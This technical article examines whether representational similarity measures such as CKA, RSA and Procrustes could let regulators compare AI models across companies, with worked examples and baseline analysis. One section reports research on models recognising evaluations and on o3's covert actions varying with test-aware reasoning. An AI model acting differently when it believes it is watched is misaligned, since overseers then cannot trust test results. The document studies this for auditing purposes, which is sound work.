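# Representational similarity measures as a tool for regulators comparing AI models across companies

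## What would a regulator be comparing, and why?

Representational similarity measures are formulas that give a single number for how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is when both process the same inputs. Researchers use them to compare artificial networks with each other and with recordings from brains. The best known are centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes distance.

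The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, keep most details of their construction private. A regulator comparing models from different companies might therefore want a similarity score as firmer evidence than the companies' own descriptions. Whether the score is reliable enough for this depends first on what it is computed from.

### From inputs to a matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned values called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in the new list is a unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. The number of units in a layer is the layer's width, written d.

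Training starts from random weights, called the seed, and adjusts them over many steps. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights, even when the models do the same job about equally well.

To compare two networks, an examiner feeds both the same n probe inputs, picks a layer in each, and records the activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's representation at a layer as the resulting matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. A thousand sentences run through a layer of width 4,096 give a matrix of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The similarity measures use only the two models' matrices.

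Language models are harder to compare because they cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and different model families often cut it differently. A layer produces one list of activations per token, so the same sentence might yield nine lists in one model and eleven in another. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including members of the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, by averaging the activations over the tokens of each sentence. Each sentence then gives one row regardless of the tokenizer, but information carried by individual tokens is lost. They used the second-to-last layer for their main analyses, and another layer would have given a different matrix. "The representation of model A" is therefore shorthand for the result of one choice of layer, probe inputs and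 averaging rule. A regulator would have to specify all three before asking two companies for anything.

### Why unit 17 has no counterpart

It doesn't work to compare the two matrices column by column, matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. A toy example with invented numbers shows why.

| Probe input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A, unit 3 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
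| "The cat slept." | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| "A dog barked." | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "Interest rates rose." | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

Model B is model A with its units reordered and one sign flipped: B's unit 1 is A's unit 3 with the sign flipped, B's unit 2 is A's unit 1, and B's unit 3 is A's unit 2. Compared unit by unit, the models look like near opposites, with correlations of −0.5 between the two first units, −0.94 between the second and −0.76 between the third. But the distances between rows are the same in both models. The cat sentence is 1.4 from the dog sentence and 4.4 from the interest-rate sentence, and the dog and interest-rate sentences are 3.6 apart.

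Real networks allow this kind of relabelling without any change in their output. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, contains feed-forward layers of the form W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Here x is the input, a list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and φ acts on each unit separately. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching entries of b₁ swaps the positions of two units. Swapping the corresponding columns of W₂ then matches the weights to the new positions, so the output is the same for every possible x.

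Other parts of the transformer can also be changed without affecting what the model computes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, can be reordered because the layer only adds up their contributions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes rotating the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If each layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and reapplies it when it writes, the model computes the same thing as before. But each unit in the rotated stream is a blend of many units in the original, so no relabelling will match them up.

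However, transformers rescale the residual stream at regular intervals, usually with a separate learned factor for each unit, and these factors restrict which changes of axes leave the model's function intact. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that models using RMSNorm, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, allow only reorderings and sign flips, unless someone first folds the factors into the neighbouring weights, which makes any rotation possible again. At width 4,096, the number of possible reorderings and sign flips still has more than 14,000 digits. Unit 17 in one model can be minus unit 203 in another while both compute exactly the same function. Sweeney applied random relabellings to seven models, from BERT-base to Llama-3.1-8B, and the outputs changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping signs at random in GPT-2, whose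 rescaling scheme does not permit it, changed the outputs by more than 100.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examined what training does in practice by comparing nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model of width 512, that differ only in seed. The best-fitting rotation from one copy's residual stream to another's was about as large as a random rotation, to within 0.1%. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recurring features, on one copy and ran it on another. It reconstructed the second copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it worked nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on. This is one independent researcher's result on very small models, and McCann leaves open whether it holds above ten billion parameters. Still, if models that differ only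 in seed do not share coordinates, models from different companies are unlikely to.

Models from different companies often also differ in width, in which case their units can't be matched one to one. The measures instead compare how the rows of each matrix relate to one another, or how well the matrices fit after some allowed transformation. A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. Klabunde and colleagues note that most measures are invariant to reordering the units, since their numbering is arbitrary, but how much more a measure should ignore is disputed.

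Models descended from the same base model are an important exception to the lack of shared coordinates. Sweeney found that they kept between 96.2% and 100% of their units in the original positions. Models from separate training runs did not, even when they were successive generations from one developer. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and between two TinyLlama runs, only 0.5% to 3.1% of units had a match that held up across different sets of prompts. Shared positions are therefore evidence of shared ancestry, though an owner who wanted to hide that ancestry could scramble the positions without harming the model.

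### Why look inside at all

Most outside testing of AI models is black-box, meaning the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

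A newer worry is that models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts from a pool of 746 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, so it does not show that they act on what they notice.

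Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) provides evidence for this, though it is a policy paper by an organisation that tests frontier models and so has some stake in the answer. In its experiments with OpenAI's o3, deleting the passages in which the model reasoned about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading a model's written reasoning does not catch every case of test awareness. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in what the model wrote.

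This is a decent case for letting examiners see activations, but a weaker one for using similarity scores. An examiner can search one model's activations for signs of deception, or of awareness that it is being tested, without comparing it to any other model. Anthropic studied Mythos Preview this way. The similarity of two models' representations also has no simple relationship to the similarity of their outputs. Klabunde and colleagues stress that models can produce similar outputs from different representations, and different outputs from seemingly similar ones. Comparing models across companies therefore needs its own justification, which depends on the claim the regulator wants the comparison to support.

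### Four claims

*Derivation* is the claim that someone made model B from model A, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), merging it with another model, or pruning parts away. Governments already care about something similar. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' "distillation campaigns" against American AI developers. The advisory listed which American model each firm had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models. Distillation trains a new model on an old one's outputs, so the new model need not inherit any weights, whereas a fine-tuned open model starts from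 all of the original's weights. People call both "copying", but a method that detects inherited weights may be useless for detecting distillation.

*Change* is the claim that this version of a model differs from the last one. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company should update its safety report when a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, for instance through further training. This is probably the easiest setting for a similarity measure, because it involves one company, usually one width and one tokenizer, and often the same unit positions. But almost any further training changes the activations somewhat, so someone has to decide how much change is material.

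*Equivalence* is the claim that two companies' models are alike inside. A regulator might want to test it because a market with five suppliers could turn out to have five near-copies with the same weaknesses. Wu and Khosla's results show that the answer depends on how similarity is measured. Pairs of models had a correlation of about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement, on the overall layout of web text, but only about 0.10 when the comparison counted only each sentence's closest neighbours. The models were broadly similar in which sentences they placed far apart but much less similar in the fine distinctions, and whether a model refuses a request may well depend on a fine distinction.

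*Transfer* is the claim that a safety finding on A also holds for B. It would save the most work, since a regulator could skip tests on B, but it is the hardest claim for a measure to support because it is about behaviour. The Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, already has a similar rule. A company need not bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model on benchmark scores, foreseeable risk scenarios and known differences. Representational similarity is not among the criteria. The company must also have good visibility into the reference model. The Code presumes a company has this for its own models, but it will rarely have it for a rival's. Even narrow findings may not transfer. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they drew out one model's awareness of testing could do little better than chance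 on another, so a reassuring result obtained with A's questions may be very weak evidence about B.

One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. A fine-tuned copy with its safeguards removed is clearly derived from the original, but it would be dangerous to assume that the original's safety findings apply to it. Two models trained separately on much the same text might pass for equivalent even though neither was derived from the other.

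### Three tests

For any of these claims, a regulator would need the score to be stable enough that the verdict stays the same after changes irrelevant to the claim, such as a different seed, a fresh sample of the same kind of probe inputs, or a switch between two reasonable measures. If two models count as alike on news articles but not on legal questions, the verdict depends on the probe inputs, and a company could fairly contest any decision based on only one set.

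A similarity score is interpretable if someone can say what it implies. A regulator can't use a score of 0.8 without knowing what two unrelated models would score, what a model and its fine-tuned copy would score, and whether a gap between two scores corresponds to any difference in behaviour. How much the regulator needs to know depends on the claim. For a claim about derivation, it may be enough that related and unrelated pairs fall into clearly separate ranges, but a claim about transfer requires a link between the score and behaviour.

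A measure also needs to resist manipulation. Academic users rarely face an opponent, but a company facing a regulator may have strong reasons to want a particular score. It may want a low score if it is accused of copying, or a high one if similarity to an approved model would spare it a round of testing. The crudest attack, relabelling, is easy. Anyone who holds the weights can reorder the units in an afternoon, and a measure that compared units one by one would then wrongly classify the result as a different model.

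## How do the measures turn activations into a score?

Relabelling the units does not change the score under any standard measure. The measures differ in how they treat other changes, and their scores for the same two tiny representations can range from 0 to 1.

In this example, two units respond to four probe inputs. Representation X has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which put the four inputs at the corners of a square. Representation Z is X with the first unit's activations tripled, so its rows are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which form a long diamond. Z separates the same inputs along the same two axes as X, but distances along the first axis are three times as large, so someone could reasonably call the two representations the same or quite different.

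Each column in both matrices averages zero. Columns of real activations rarely do, so most measures first subtract each column's mean, which is called centring. Because of centring, adding the same constants to every row doesn't change any of the scores below.

### Tables of inputs: RSA and CKA

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008 for neuroscience, where nobody can match the neurons of one brain to those of another, let alone to the units of a computer model. Their way round the problem was to compare inputs with inputs inside each system first. The examiner computes the distance between every pair of rows in X, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers, does the same for Z, and correlates the two lists:

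RSA(X, Z) = corr(distances in X, distances in Z)

The correlation is usually a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances from smallest to largest.

Four inputs have six distances between them. In X, the two pairs of opposite corners are 2 apart and the four pairs of adjacent corners are 1.41 apart. In Z, inputs 1 and 2 are 6 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are 2 apart, and the other four pairs are 3.16 apart. Inputs 3 and 4 tied for the farthest pair in X but are the closest pair in Z, while inputs 1 and 2 are still the farthest. These two effects cancel exactly, so RSA is 0.

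Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, though its standard linear version is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976. CKA uses inner products where RSA uses distances. The inner product of two rows multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the rows are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ holds the inner products of all n × n pairs of rows in X, and L = ZZᵀ holds those for Z. Then

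CKA(X, Z) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√ΣKᵢⱼ² × √ΣLᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with each treated as a long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the division removes the effect of overall scale.

In the example, K has a block of 1s and −1s for inputs 1 and 2, another for inputs 3 and 4, and zeros elsewhere. L is the same except that its first block has 9s and −9s. The top of the fraction is 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40 and the bottom is √8 × √328 ≈ 51.2, so CKA is 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78.

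Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the distances between inputs can be computed from a Gram matrix. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. So RSA and CKA start from the same information about X and Z, and the gap between 0 and 0.78 comes entirely from the last step. RSA's ranking discards the sizes of the numbers, while CKA's cosine depends mostly on the largest ones.

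The plain CKA formula also inflates scores when there are few inputs relative to units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

### Fitting one representation onto the other: Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes works on the activations directly. It rotates or reflects Z until it fits X as closely as possible, and the score is the mismatch that remains:

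d(X, Z) = min ‖X − ZQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

Here ‖·‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The idea comes from the statistics of shape, where the "shape" of a set of points is what remains after ignoring its position, size and orientation. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) argue for using it on neural networks.

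Finding the best Q takes no trial and error. It comes from the singular value decomposition of ZᵀX, a standard factorisation into two rotations and a list of non-negative numbers, the singular values. The distance then has a closed form:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Z‖² − 2‖XᵀZ‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. In the example XᵀZ has singular values 6 and 2, so d² = 4 + 20 − 2 × 8 = 8 and d = 2.83.

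The raw distance has an awkward property. Rotate X by any angle and double it, and the layout is the same apart from its size. Yet this copy is 2.00 from X, not much closer than Z is. For that reason *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) normalises the representations first. Dividing each by its norm leads to a similarity between 0 and 1:

normalised Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀZ‖\* / (‖X‖ × ‖Z‖)

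The doubled copy now scores 1, and Z scores 8/√80 = 0.89. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses an equivalent formula. Ding and colleagues report the squared distance between the normalised matrices, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.21 for Z.

The formula also works for models of different widths, since XᵀZ can be rectangular. According to Harvey and colleagues, this is equivalent to padding the narrower representation with columns of zeros before rotating. Their main result is that anyone with the two Gram matrices can compute the Procrustes distance without fitting a rotation or seeing the activations. CKA can be computed from the same matrices, so the two measures are more closely related than they appear.

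CKA and Procrustes differ in how much weight they give the minor directions. The numerator of CKA equals the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀZ, which is 36 + 4, so the second direction supplies a tenth. Procrustes adds the singular values without squaring them, 6 + 2, so the second direction supplies a quarter. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of directions, most with little variance, so the gap can be wider. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores can differ two- or threefold. They also derived limits on how far apart the scores can be, but the limits loosen as the number of directions grows.

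### Matching combinations of units: the CCA family

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more than a rotation. It looks for a weighted combination of X's units and a weighted combination of Z's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair of combinations, each uncorrelated with the ones already found on its own side, and continues until the narrower representation has no directions left. With d the smaller of the two widths, the score is the average:

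CCA(X, Z) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_d) / d

In the example, Z's first unit is three times X's first unit and their second units are identical, so both pairs correlate perfectly and CCA is 1.00.

Two variants try to stop CCA from giving noise the same weight as signal. Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017. It first drops the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and then runs CCA on what is left. Morcos and colleagues followed in 2018 with PWCCA, which keeps every direction but takes a weighted average:

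PWCCA(X, Z) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the i-th combination of X's units and xⱼ is X's j-th column. A combination gets more weight if it accounts for more of the original activations. Both variants also score 1.00 on the example, because every correlation they could average is 1. The PWCCA weights come from the first model only, so comparing company A's model with company B's can give a different number from comparing B's with A's.

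Kornblith and colleagues showed how this family relates to CKA. Write uᵢ and vⱼ for the principal directions of the two Gram matrices (their eigenvectors), and λᵢ and μⱼ for the variance along each. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations is the sum of all the squared overlaps ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², divided by the number of directions. CKA uses the same overlaps but multiplies each by λᵢμⱼ:

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

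So CKA is roughly CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. The stretch in Z changes only the variances, so it changes the CKA score but not the CCA score.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

Neighbourhood measures discard most of the geometry. For each input, the examiner lists its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Z, and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap(X, Z) = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k

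Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind, called mutual nearest neighbours, in their 2024 paper on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models are converging on a shared representation of the world. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid measure from Huh and colleagues' paper that applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours of each other in both models.

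With k = 2, inputs 1 and 2 both have inputs 3 and 4 as their neighbours in X and in Z. Input 3 has inputs 1 and 2 as its neighbours in X. In Z its nearest neighbour is input 4, and inputs 1 and 2 tie for second place, so only one of its two neighbours is the same in both, whichever way we break the tie. The same is true of input 4, whose nearest neighbour in Z is input 3. The overlap is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.75.

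### One pair, many scores

The table shows which changes leave each score unchanged, and the score each measure gives the stretched representation Z and the rotated and doubled copy of X.

| Measure | Invariant to rotation and reflection | Invariant to uniform rescaling | Invariant to any invertible linear map | X against Z | X against the rotated, doubled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
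| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the cut | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | yes | yes | no | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 2, Euclidean distance) | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | yes | yes | no | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw Procrustes distance (0 means identical) | yes | no | no | 2.83 | 2.00 |

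An invertible linear map is any mixing and stretching of the units that another linear map can undo, such as tripling one unit's activations. Reordering the units does not change the score in any row. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as an exception, but its weights are sums over the units, which do not depend on the units' order.

Researchers use the same name for different calculations, so the name of a measure does not determine the score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally measured the distance between two inputs as one minus the correlation of their rows. That version of RSA is not invariant to rotation. Rotating X by 45 degrees changes its first row to (0.71, 0.71), which has no variation across units, so its correlation with any other row is undefined. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compares the two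 lists with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, which changes the example's score from 0 to 0.32. Cosine distance, which depends only on the directions of the rows and not their lengths, changes it to 1.

Scores from the other measures also depend on how they are calculated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) converts the raw Procrustes distance into a similarity by dividing it by the norm of the second representation and subtracting the result from 1. X against Z then scores 0.37, while Z against X scores −0.41. Neighbour overlap falls to 0.67 in the Jaccard version, which divides by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists, and rises to 1 with cosine distance. All of these choices are legitimate and used in published papers. But if a rule required "an RSA of at least 0.8" and specified nothing further, X and Z would pass under some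 calculations and fail under others.

### Too many units, too few inputs

Raghu and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should be invariant to any invertible linear map, as CCA is, because a network can often undo such a map. The next layer's weights can absorb the inverse, just as they can undo a reordering of the units.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unchanged by multiplication by any invertible matrix cannot distinguish between representations that have enough columns. Suppose two representations X and Y each have n rows and the same number of columns, at least n, and no row in either is a weighted sum of that representation's other rows. Then some invertible matrix turns X exactly into Y, so the measure must give X and Y the same score against any third representation, whatever the two models have learned.

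To prove this, we add rows to X until it is square and invertible, do the same to Y, and call the results X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′, so the original rows satisfy XA = Y. For example, with two inputs and two units, suppose X has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then XA = A, so choosing A = Y turns X into any invertible Y.

Centring the activations removes one dimension, so CCA can no longer distinguish between models once the layer width reaches n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With a thousand sentences and two layers of width 4,096, practically any pair of models would get a perfect CCA score, even if one were trained and the other had random weights.

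This is less of a problem for language models, because a regulator can nearly always find another hundred thousand sentences. Kornblith and colleagues were considering image networks, some of which have more units in a layer than there are images in the training set. Using more inputs takes more resources, though, and Williams and colleagues found that the more transformations a measure permits, the more inputs it needs before its score stabilizes.

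Their second objection holds for any number of inputs. Linear maps affect training because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to learn first along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different seeds also have similar high-variance directions. CCA ignores variance, so it gives a direction that carries half the variance the same weight as one that is mostly noise. This is probably partly why CKA did far better than CCA at matching corresponding layers of image networks trained from different seeds.

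Still, variance is only a rough guide to importance. A feature that is active on three of a thousand probe inputs adds very little variance, even if it determines whether the model refuses a request. A difference in such a feature can have almost no effect on the CKA score. The theorem rules out one extreme, but it does not show that weighting by variance is right for a safety question.

### When a regulator ranks many models

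Twenty models make 190 pairs. Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Two models close to a single reference model must therefore be fairly close to each other, so a regulator using such a distance can compare each model with the reference and infer the rest.

Researchers often turn a similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1, but this distance can violate the triangle inequality. For example, let B be the representation X from above, let A have only X's first unit, and let C have only its second. CKA is 0.71 both between A and B and between B and C, so each distance is 0.29. A separates only the first two inputs and C only the last two, so the CKA between A and C is 0 and their distance is 1, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29.

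Converting CKA, which is a cosine, to an angle fixes this. The angles here are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the triangle inequality. The angles also show that a chain of comparisons guarantees little. If A and B score 0.95, and so do B and C, A and C could score as low as 0.805.

Williams and colleagues looked for violations in real data, using one minus the normalised Procrustes similarity. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation; with RSA, 14 were. Among image networks from a public collection, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs were involved in at least one. They had expected violations where many networks lie close together, and a regulator would face the same situation in a market full of near-copies.

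Switching from cosines to angles does not change which pair ranks as most similar, since a higher cosine always means a smaller angle, but it can change the grouping. When Williams and colleagues sorted brain regions into a family tree by similarity, the trees from the two versions agreed only about 85%. A regulator's claim that five companies' models form one cluster could therefore depend on whether the measure uses cosines or angles.

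### Similar under which changes?

We can't say whether X and Z are similar until we decide whether a threefold stretch is a real difference or only another description of the same thing. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue more generally that anyone making a claim about representations should state which changes count as mere redescription, what object they extracted, how they extracted it, and what they assert about it. Their paper is mainly about the idea that models encode concepts as directions in their activations, but they extend the argument to comparisons between models.

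They apply this to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models' representations are converging. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map relates them, convergence can be nearly trivial, because by Kornblith's theorem all models look the same on a small enough set of inputs. If only rotations, reflections and shifts are allowed, models with different widths, tokenizers and training objectives will generally not match. The hypothesis could therefore be true or false depending on which maps are allowed, and its supporters usually don't specify them. A regulator's finding that two companies' models are "equivalent inside" would be ambiguous in the same way.

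Yao and colleagues argue that if a change to the weights alters the score but not the model's function, the score describes that particular set of weights rather than the function. The permitted changes must therefore include at least those that the architecture allows where the examiner reads the activations.

Attention layers show why it matters where in the model the activations come from. They compare tokens by multiplying each entry of one list of numbers, the query, by the matching entry of another, the key, and adding up the products. In the basic design, someone can triple one entry of every query and divide the matching entry of every key by three, and the sums stay the same. If X held a model's queries, this edit would turn it into Z without changing the model's outputs, yet CKA would fall to 0.78 and RSA to 0. The same edit has no effect on activations in the residual stream. Rotary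 position encoding, common in current language models, allows fewer such changes but still permits some uneven stretching. CKA is therefore a poor choice for comparing queries or keys.

Yao and colleagues raise and accept the objection that an examiner has one set of weights to study, and that its geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that nobody should attribute the geometry to anything more general until it has proved stable across seeds and training runs.

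How much the objection matters depends on which claim the regulator is testing. A claim that one model was derived from another is about a particular set of weights, so even arbitrary details such as the positions of units can count as evidence. Equivalence and transfer are claims about what models do, so a score that changes when a model's function stays the same is a bad basis for either.

The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish which changes matter for safety, but it shows that choosing a measure means choosing which differences count. An examiner who wants to know whether the same simple linear readout could recover the same facts from both models has reason to use CCA with plenty of inputs, and to accept its perfect score for X and Z. If the examiner instead suspects that further training has made one distinction three times as prominent, they need a measure that detects the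 stretch.

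## Do larger models look more alike only because they are larger?

A measure's null baseline is the score it gives two unrelated models. An examiner can estimate it by shuffling the rows of model B's activation matrix, leaving model A's unchanged, and computing the score again. A's activations for one input are then paired with B's activations for another, so any remaining agreement has nothing to do with how the models treat particular inputs. Ideally the score would drop to about zero, but with ordinary CKA it can stay above 0.9, and it tends to stay higher for wider models. An examiner who didn't check the baseline could mistake two unrelated models for copies.

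The square and the diamond, X and Z, had a CKA of 0.78. There are 24 ways to pair the four rows of X with the four rows of Z, few enough to check by hand. Eight of them, including the correct one, give 0.78, and the other sixteen give 0.39, so the average is 0.52. With only four inputs, a CKA of 0.78 is no evidence that X and Z have anything in common.

### Where the baseline comes from

The average over all shuffles has an exact formula. The top of the CKA fraction adds up the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. The diagonal entries Kᵢᵢ and Lᵢᵢ are the squared lengths of the rows, which are never negative, so they raise the score whichever rows the shuffle puts together. If tr K is the sum of K's diagonal, they contribute tr K × tr L / n on average. Centring makes all the entries of each Gram matrix sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of K must sum to −tr K and those of L to −tr L. The two minus signs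 cancel, and these entries contribute another tr K × tr L / (n(n − 1)). Together that makes tr K × tr L / (n − 1), and dividing by the bottom of the CKA fraction gives

average shuffled CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1), with PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, and statisticians have long known the same result for the RV coefficient. The λᵢ are the variances along a model's principal directions, and PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. A representation that spreads its variance equally over D directions has a participation ratio of D. X has equal variance along two directions, so its ratio is 2. Z has nine times as much variance along the first direction as along the second, so its ratio is 1.22. The formula then gives √(2 × 1.22) / 3 = 0.52, the same average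 as the count.

The ratio in this formula comes from the n probe inputs, and a small sample understates it, since n inputs can't reveal more than n − 1 directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate law for this. When the examiner records every unit, it reads 1/PR ≈ 1/n + 1/D, where D is the ratio that unlimited inputs would give. Rearranging gives PR ≈ nD/(n + D), and for two unrelated models with the same D the baseline becomes

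null baseline of ordinary CKA ≈ D / (D + n)

| Participation ratio D | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

These approximations fit Gaussian noise well, but they assume that the rows have similar lengths and that n and D are both fairly large, so the top row is only a rough guide. If the two models have different participation ratios, the baseline is the geometric mean of their separate baselines. For example, a model with D = 50 and one with D = 4,096 would score about 0.44 on 200 inputs.

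Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe tested the effect in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices, which had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, although every matrix was pure noise. (The approximation above predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71.) They also compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For the magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was the same whether or not they had shuffled the brain data, so the baseline accounted for all of the apparent agreement.

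Models that really are related get inflated scores too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* for two Gaussian representations that share part of their signal. With the number of inputs fixed, ordinary CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared signal is. In their setup, the score is roughly b + (1 − b) × the true CKA, where b is the baseline score of an unrelated pair. If b is 0.95, a pair with a true CKA of 0.25 scores about 0.96, and all pairs, from unrelated to identical, score between roughly 0.95 and 1.

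For some measures, the chance baseline does not rise with width. Two random lists of k neighbours, drawn from the n − 1 other inputs, share a fraction k/(n − 1) on average. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01 at any width. RSA's baseline also stayed near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, while the baseline for Procrustes similarity rose with width.

### Width is only a rough guide

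A layer of width 4,096 has a participation ratio of 4,096 only if it spreads its variance evenly over every direction, and trained language models usually fall far below that. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in some models, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. Others, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of directions at every depth. The difference comes from a few outlier units with very large activations. Values reach about 8,000 in the Qwen model, compared with 30 to 40 in the Llama model. If a single direction carries 90% of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1.24.

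*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result. In a standard transformer with two billion parameters, the feed-forward activations effectively used less than 5% of the width by about the tenth layer. That figure is based on the energy in each unit rather than the variance along principal directions, so it isn't a participation ratio in the sense used here, but the gap between effective and full width is large.

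The bottom row of the table is therefore a worst case. Two models of the same width could have baselines of 0.01 and 0.7 on the same 200 inputs. Nobody could tell which was which from the published specifications, so a regulator would have to measure the baseline for each pair. A very low baseline isn't necessarily better, because CKA then depends almost entirely on one or two directions.

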